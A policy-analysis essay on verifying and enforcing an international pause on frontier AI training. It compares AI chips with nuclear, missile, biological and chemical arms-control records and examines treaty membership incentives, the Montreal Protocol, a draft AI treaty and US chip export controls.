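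*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

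If B's own research and its learning from A both ran twice as fast as in the main example, and the gap between A and B stayed the same, B would catch up in about 6.7 months instead of 12. That is just below the critical window, so the agreement would not start at the baseline monitoring cost. This calculation may overstate the effect, because the example already begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and a six-month lead means a larger gap when progress is fast. METR also studied a leading company with its full computing power, and a hidden programme in B would probably have less.

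AI assistance could partly make up for that shortage. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress requires AI to make researchers roughly ten times as productive. She assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods. If so, a hidden team with a tenfold productivity boost and a tenth of the chips would find better methods as fast as an unaided team with all the chips. Inspectors might therefore have to reconsider whether a missing cluster is too small to matter.

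A model's time horizon, another common measure, is easy to confuse with a response window. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model may finish them much faster than a person. We therefore can't tell directly from a horizon of 20 hours whether A has 6 or 12 months to respond.

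The growth of these horizons is more useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. If, for illustration, horizons doubled every four months and B secretly kept up that pace, its models' horizon would grow eightfold in a 12-month window and a little over threefold in 6.9 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's horizon data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

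However, progress on benchmarks may not carry over to practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If secret military or research projects are similarly messy, B would gain less from each month of cheating, and A would have longer to respond than the benchmarks suggest.

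## What happened when states cheated on arms-control treaties or stayed outside them?

For about fifty years, nuclear inspectors have tried to detect cheating in time for an effective response. Their record and those of the missile, biological and chemical weapons treaties show how often such efforts succeed and what governments do with the evidence.

### How much material, and how soon?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits every other member never to acquire them. Those other members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations.

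The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a uranium bomb work. Some critics think a state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

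The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should notice that material has gone missing. The next table compares these goals with the IAEA's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
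| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the time a cheater needs. If inspectors come every 30 days and the work takes 10 days, a state that starts just after a visit finishes 20 days before the next one. If it starts on a random day, inspectors have a one-in-three chance of arriving in time. The IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and unannounced visits, and its estimates of how long the work takes leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

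This system has worked well at declared sites. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full NPT safeguards. States that sought nuclear weapons built their plants at other sites.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was an NPT member, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. They were there to check the material Iraq had reported and had very little power to look for anything else. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to some of those they inspected. The IAEA missed it, and it came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By then Iraq had nearly made a weapon.

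The negotiators who designed the inspections around 1970 knew that a state might build a hidden plant. Historians say they didn't design the inspections to find one because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report such plants, thought most states couldn't build a complete one, and believed no government would let inspectors roam its territory. Baker notes that these explanations often come with little evidence. Intelligence agencies did not reliably find and report Iraq's plants, and the technology became easier to acquire.

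In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors wider powers. A state with such a protocol must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories and some nuclear research. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can take samples almost anywhere else in the country, for example by wiping a wall with a cloth to pick up any unexplained particles of uranium.

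The protocol is voluntary, and countries have been slow to adopt and apply it. By 2021 it was in force in 132 states that also had full safeguards, but the IAEA was still working out whether 60 of them had any undeclared activity. Inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but he calls it nearly untested against secret weapons programmes because hardly any state has pursued a bomb while it was in force.

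### North Korea was caught early

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted full safeguards in 1992. Within months, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium was undeclared. North Korea refused, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council.

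Detection had worked well enough to show that North Korea's declaration was false. But the treaty sets no penalty for a violation, and the Security Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. The freeze held until 2002, when it collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

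North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said it needed only one more day because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended that notice a day before it took effect. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test.

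North Korea's case resembles State B's strategy of preparing as a member and then withdrawing. North Korea had years to learn how to run reactors and separate plutonium before it left. The 1994 deal probably delayed the bomb, but it never forced North Korea to account for the missing plutonium.

### States that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so building nuclear weapons did not violate it. Inspectors see only the reactors and materials that each country has agreed to open. In 2024 they concluded that these items had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The finding is accurate but does not cover the rest of these countries' nuclear programmes.

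India and Pakistan openly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, unlike Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions on the two countries after the 1998 tests but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted their help after the September 11 attacks. Better detection would have made little difference in either case, because the tests were public and other governments soon cared more about other goals than about punishing India and Pakistan.

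States outside a treaty sometimes give up their weapons for reasons of their own. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and joined the NPT in 1991.

### Iran since 2002

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group and Western intelligence services exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, as AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* recounts. IAEA inspectors had not found it. They then established that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council eventually imposed sanctions.

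The sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and six world powers agreed to lift sanctions. Negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, which gave other governments time to respond. Inspectors could continuously monitor the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges, and Iran needed approval to buy nuclear equipment abroad.

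President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) says his administration objected that the deal was too weak on enrichment and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them openly. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, not far from the 90% normally used in weapons. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks.

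Inspectors detected most of this promptly because Iran announced much of it. They also found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. But Iran had complied in return for sanctions relief, and it lost most of that relief when the United States restored the sanctions.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States later joined the attack, and together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to its latest confidential report, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

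Some inspections resumed after the 2025 war. In November of that year, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had not visited any declared nuclear facility since June, in a statement the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

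Access has improved only slightly since then. Grossi told the board in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025.

The largest gap in inspectors' knowledge of Iran's program concerns its uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of it on June 13, 2025, but the IAEA cannot establish how much remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, but inspectors have not seen it for almost eighteen months.

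Iran and the four Western governments disagree about who is to blame for the inspectors' absence. The governments accept that safety concerns after the attacks disrupted inspections, but they say that no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from returning. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), the Iranian state media outlet Press TV reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. Iran also has a practical reason to refuse inspections, because the findings could help an enemy choose targets.

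Negotiators have not settled what will happen to the uranium. In June 2026, American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute it and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the security chief has since repeated that Iran will not send the uranium abroad. Inspectors would have to be present to confirm any dilution inside Iran.

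### Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side stationed up to 30 people outside a missile plant on the other's territory to check what came out. The total ban made their work easier, because a single banned missile anywhere was a violation.

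The right to make these inspections expired in 2001, and each country then relied on satellites and other intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, later explained that Russia had tested the missile to ranges beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some circumstances, and to shorter ranges from a mobile one. Together the tests let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

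Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. But Coats dated the first tests to the late 2000s, and the United States did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014 or leave the treaty until 2019. Russia denied the violation, accused the United States of breaches, and kept the missile. Leaving the treaty gave the United States back the right to build such missiles, which is the kind of response Iklé thought too weak to deter cheating.

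New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. It suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments promised to stay within the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

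New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so its limits and inspection rights lapsed in February 2026. Russia's refusal to comply had been obvious from the first day, and the remaining dispute was over Ukraine. An earlier treaty, START I, had let either side suspend almost the whole inspection system in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces, because both militaries considered the survival of those forces more important than verification.

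### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but no inspectors enforce it. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention but secretly ran a germ weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. It employed more than 50,000 people and produced large stocks of anthrax and smallpox. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

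Western governments learned how large the programme was only from defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and then Ken Alibek in 1992. This tempers the hope that insiders will expose a secret AI project. If 50,000 people kept the secret for 16 years before the first major defection, each person's chance of revealing it in a given year was about one in 800,000. Many staff probably didn't know the programme's purpose, so the chance was higher for those who did. But even if only 5,000 knew, it was about one in 80,000, far below the 1% used earlier to illustrate what whistleblowers might achieve.

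After the Cold War, experts spent years designing inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. Ambassador Donald Mahley objected that a violator could "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Iraq had shown that this danger was real, but rejecting the draft left the convention without inspectors. It still has none, and in 2024 Wasil and colleagues put its permanent support staff at three.

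The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check declared sites and investigate alleged attacks. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack near Damascus, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it hadn't declared everything, and its forces kept using chemical weapons.

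Investigators repeatedly confirmed chemical attacks, but assigning blame was harder. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the UN inquiry that had found Syria responsible. OPCW members then voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States and its allies also bombed Syrian military sites in 2017 and 2018. It is not certain that any of these measures ended the violations, and the government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

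### Did detection fail, or the response?

In the next table, a failure of detection means that inspectors or rival governments missed a large violation for years. A failure of response means that they knew enough to act, but the violator kept most of what it had gained or the agreement broke down.

| Violation | How others found out | What followed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | After its defeat in 1991 | UN inspectors dismantled it | Detection |
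| Soviet germ weapons | From a defector in 1989 | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 | Detection |
| Iran's secret enrichment | From an opposition group and spies in 2002 | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal | Detection |
| North Korea's false declaration | From inspectors in 1992 | A freeze, withdrawal and a bomb | Response |
| Iran's breaches since 2019 | From inspectors and Iran itself | Sanctions, two wars and lost access | Response |
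| Russia's INF missile | From US intelligence by 2014 | The treaty ended and Russia kept the missile | Response |
| Syria's chemical attacks | From investigators, often within months | Suspended voting rights and limited air strikes | Response |
| Russia's refusal of New START inspections | Immediately | The treaty ran out | Response |

By this count, responses failed in five cases and detection failed in three. Iran's recent breaches are the hardest to classify, because the United States left the deal first and the later bombing caused inspectors to lose access. The table leaves out India, Pakistan and Israel because they broke no treaty obligation.

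Baker also lists four less famous cases in which the IAEA failed to notice an NPT member's secret nuclear work in time: Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia and South Korea. Adding them to the tally would give seven failures of detection and five of response. But Israel discovered Syria's reactor early enough to bomb it in 2007, so national intelligence detected it in time even though the IAEA did not.

We can be more confident about where each kind of failure happened. Detection failed where inspectors had little or no right to search for undeclared sites. Governments can fix this, and partly did with the Additional Protocol. Responses failed under both strong and weak inspection systems, because other governments were divided, had more pressing goals or were unwilling to accept the consequences of acting. An AI agreement would need chip tracking and inspection rights to detect violations, but even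 if those worked perfectly, the problem of getting governments to respond would remain.

Both counts suffer from selection bias, because notorious violations are written about far more than quiet compliance. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, about 182 of them non-nuclear members of the NPT. Baker cites a count of seven non-nuclear members that have ever pursued a bomb while in the treaty, or about 4% of the 182. But many of the others had neither the means nor the wish to try. If only 60 had been capable of pursuing one, the rate would be nearly 12%.

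The other bias is that undiscovered cheating can't be counted, so detection probably fails more often than it appears to. Baker doubts that many successful nuclear programmes remain secret, because a state that wants to deter enemies or gain prestige eventually has to show what it has built. A government has less reason to reveal biological weapons, and the same might be true of an AI system that worked best while rivals didn't know about it.

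### How AI chips compare with earlier weapons

The entries in this table are broad judgements, and the AI column draws on the earlier estimates of site sizes and training times.

| | Fissile material | Missiles | Pathogens | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Radiation and stray particles can reveal it, but hidden plants have escaped notice | High, especially during flight tests | Very low, since an ordinary laboratory may be enough | High for the largest data centres, low below about 10 megawatts |
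| Civilian use | Mostly power and research reactors | Little, apart from space rockets | Medicine and farming | Most of the economy |
| Copying | Impossible | Easy for a design, but someone must build each missile | Easy, since a small sample grows | Hard for chips, very easy for a trained model |
| Time to breakout | Days to a year from diverted material | Usually years | Perhaps weeks or months once a laboratory is ready | About 100 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 290,000 H100s |
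| Response | Sanctions or air strikes, with mixed results | Build matching missiles | Vaccines and treatment, because retaliation can't stop an outbreak | Resume training while there is still time to catch up |

Baker concluded in 2023 that the main obstacles to verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. For that to happen, he thought, engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could quickly strengthen later.

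Inspectors can count chips much as they count containers of uranium, and far fewer companies make advanced chips than handle nuclear material. Nuclear history also shows that rivals will accept surprisingly intrusive checks. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors count warheads under soft covers that hid the design.

The advice to start small also fits the record. Safeguards began with research reactors before they covered whole countries, and on-site inspections covered medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Monitoring can even begin before a treaty takes effect. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests has never taken effect, but the sensors that states built for it detected all six North Korean tests. Governments could likewise start a chip registry before they agree on a cap.

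The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on copying, traces of past use and the pace of change. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it away, but a government that has trained a forbidden model can hide copies almost anywhere. Uranium dust can show what a facility was used for, but a chip leaves no similar trace unless someone has built a secure log into it. The amount of uranium that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb has stayed the same for decades, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model.

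AI's rapid growth also makes it dangerous to wait for a scandal before improving inspections. Six years passed between the exposure of Iraq's nuclear programme and the Model Additional Protocol, and many states took much longer to adopt it. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI computing capacity would increase about 1,300-fold in six years. To avoid such a delay, Baker wants inspectors to have flexible powers from the start. Changes to nuclear inspections that a majority of IAEA members could approve came much faster than those that each country had to ratify.

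His cost estimate also needs updating. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, and he calculated that inspecting AI data centres would cost roughly the same or less. AI computing capacity has since grown more than 50-fold. Inspection costs have probably risen much less, because they depend more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

The main limit on his optimism is that he studied only verification. The successes he records for the strongest systems cover what inspectors found while governments let them work, and Iran and Russia have both shown how easily a government can end that access. AI also seems to differ most from the nuclear case in the table's response row. Other governments had fourteen years to respond between North Korea's exposure and its first test, whereas in Gan's main example, A has at most twelve months from the start of B's secret programme.

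## Can trade rules and chip supply reach states that do not join?

State O could stay outside an AI pause, as India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT. A and B can't accuse O of defection, but they may be able to make staying out worse for O than joining.

### Why countries stay outside

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett models treaties that benefit every country, including those that don't sign. Each country chooses whether to restrain itself. If z countries do, every country gains d × z, and each of those z countries loses c. Members decide together whether restraint is worthwhile, while outsiders decide alone and never find it so. Barrett shows that the number of members settles at the smallest whole number above c / d.

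Suppose there are five countries, d is 3, c is 4, and two countries join. Each member gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, and each outsider gets 6. Neither member leaves, because the other would then leave too and both would get nothing. No outsider joins, because it would get 5 as the third member, less than the 6 it gets by staying out. If all five joined, each would get 11.

| Cost of restraint (c) | Countries that join | Total gain if all five joined | Total gain achieved |
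|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 55 | 22 |
| 7 | 3 | 40 | 24 |
| 10 | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Membership is therefore largest when cooperation brings the least benefit. If restraint is only slightly beneficial, the treaty needs every member, and each knows that leaving would end it. A country can leave and still enjoy the benefits when restraint is more valuable, because the others will continue without it.

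The result depends on Barrett's simple equations. Karp and Simon (2012) use a more general model and find conditions under which many countries join even when the potential gains are large. Barrett also treats all countries as identical, whereas in AI a few matter far more than the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, contains a rough 2025 estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. Two members could make a useful start, but they would soon need others.

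Barrett finds that membership stays small even when he assumes that members always keep their promises. He concludes that deterring free riders is harder than enforcing compliance. The worst a member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can deter leaving can also deter cheating. This holds only if all states can see what the others are doing. A state that is afraid to leave an AI pause openly might still cheat in secret.

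### How the Montreal Protocol changed the choice

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. A country outside it could have benefited from the ozone layer's protection while still selling the chemicals, so the negotiators restricted trade with non-parties. The rules, which the UN Environment Programme publishes as *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

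In the five-country example with c at 4, an outsider always loses 1 by joining. A trade ban that made each outsider lose more than 1 would therefore bring them all in. Suppose instead that an outsider loses 0.4 for every member that refuses to trade with it. With two members it loses 0.8, which is not enough to make it join. But if the members pay a third country to join, each remaining outsider would lose 1.2 by staying out, so they join too.

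Something similar happened with CFCs, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). South Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. India and China would not join without funding, so richer members set up a fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million to cover those two countries. Membership then rose quickly, to 163 by 1997. The OECD cautions that nobody can separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the money, since countries also had other reasons to join.

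The trade rules aimed to attract members and to stop production from moving to non-parties. Brack notes that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the second aim helped with the first. If CFC factories had moved to non-parties, they would have undone the members' own cuts, so members had a reason to carry out their threat to ban trade. Outsiders believed the threat, and by his account nobody ever had to impose the ban.

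Barrett doubts that this success would be easy to repeat. Harsher sanctions are usually less credible, and a country that considers them unfair may retaliate with its own. Ozone was also an unusually favourable case. The benefits were so large relative to the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the replacements.

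### Which conditions carry over to AI?

Chips resemble CFCs in some useful ways. They are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and an outsider without its own factories has to buy them from members or their allies. The threat to withhold them could also be credible, because O might use the chips to train the systems that A and B had agreed not to build.

But A's chip companies would lose customers and might have nothing to sell in place of the forbidden product. Their governments would come under pressure to grant exceptions. A pause also asks countries to give up something they may want very badly, whereas CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap to replace.

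A ban on what O produces with its AI would be much harder to enforce than a ban on chips. The Montreal negotiators considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts advised against it in 1993 because finding the traces would have cost far more than it was worth, and some products had no detectable traces. A customs officer would have the same difficulty with a drug or a piece of software that a forbidden model had helped to design.

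The Montreal Protocol also exempts a non-party from its main trade bans if the non-party supplies data and a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully. A similar exemption in an AI agreement could suit a government that is willing to accept limits on AI but unwilling or unable to sign. Taiwan might be one.

### A draft treaty for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest attempt to write such rules for AI. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the agreement day to day.

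| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft would require each member, within 120 days, to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Companies could still own their chips and use them to run existing models. The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and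 ways to make them.

Members would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would need authorisation to sell non-parties other advanced chips. The draft defines an advanced chip as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes many of the chips in phones and cars. A non-party could still rent monitored chips in a member's data centre, but the commentary suggests that members could end this access too if necessary.

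Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead. Sales of chipmaking equipment would require the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. These exit terms directly address State B's strategy of preparing as a member and then withdrawing. But a government that had decided to race would have strong reason to refuse them, and the commentary acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

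### How would the members escalate?

For disputes between members, Article XI sets out these steps:

1. A member notifies the other of its concern. The other must acknowledge this within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the first member may ask the Executive Council for help and request an inspection. If the Council approves one, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours.
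3. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII covers Protective Actions, which members may take against non-parties as well as one another. It describes them as a last resort. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, other measures must come first, and the text lists four:

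- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- asset restrictions
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The list is open-ended, and members don't have to use the measures in that order. Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chip clusters to military strikes on AI hardware. A member would need credible evidence of a violation, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would also have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

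The procedure has a large gap because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had cheated. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, and at first those two countries would be its only members. Each could still take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, but it would have much the same choice without a treaty. The procedure would put far more pressure on O than on A or B.

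### What have US chip controls achieved?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are a demanding test of chip supply as leverage, because few states that might stay outside an agreement could resist as well as China can.

Most of these chips come from Taiwan, where American officials have no power to search or arrest anyone. The United States reaches them through its foreign direct product rules. These rules cover certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC needs an American licence to make a covered chip for a restricted Chinese customer. TSMC's exposure, in the sense used earlier for fines on foreign firms, is very large because Washington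 could cut it off from those tools and from its American customers if it disobeyed.

The rules work only if the manufacturer knows who the customer is. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC, which had apparently made the chip for another Chinese firm, stopped shipping to that firm.

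Buyers can also smuggle finished chips, though the total number smuggled is very uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, far more than prosecutors have proved. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, or 1% of the estimate.

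Chinese laboratories also found a legal route to restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule is just over two weeks old, but if this forecast is right, it would slow Moonshot considerably without stopping it. In an AI agreement, such a delay could give members more time to respond to a non-party.

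China also makes its own AI chips. Huawei designs the best known, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces them with older machines, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell China its most advanced ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the US export-control agency, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is less than half the number smuggled in each year, if the estimate of 450,000 is right. Chinese output has probably grown since.

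Export controls give China a reason to make more of its own chips. In 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expects to lose its foreign supply again may prefer domestic chips even when better foreign ones are on sale.

Epoch's estimates of how far China trails the United States in computing power suggest that the controls have had some effect, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, which would have produced a gap anyway. The record supports using chip supply to delay a determined outsider, but there is much less reason to think that A and B could indefinitely prevent one from training large models.

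### When the same lever serves rivalry

A trade ban persuades a country to join only if the country gains by joining. Suppose full access to members' chips is worth 10 to an outside country, O, and the freedom to train without limits, which it would give up by joining, is worth 4. If O has no other source of chips, it does better by joining. If its own factories can supply 60% of the value of full access, it does just as well outside. If the members regard O as a rival and would give it only half the access even after it joined, O would have no reason to join once its own factories could supply 10%.

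Washington already uses chip controls to keep its lead over China, so it can't threaten to withhold the chips they cover. It could offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington wouldn't tighten them again. Iran's experience with sanctions relief gives Beijing reason to doubt that.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a conflict over power underlies any such bargain and that inspections can't resolve it. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, while Washington might not accept one that let China catch up. Friedman is criticising Plan A, the scenario for a long US-Chinese slowdown, but his argument also applies to the draft treaty. He still considers conditional relief from export controls worthwhile as one of several smaller steps.

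Friedman also objects that plans like this treat Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as minor complications. All four have their own interests and could bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Other governments therefore hold part of the leverage that A and B would need against O.

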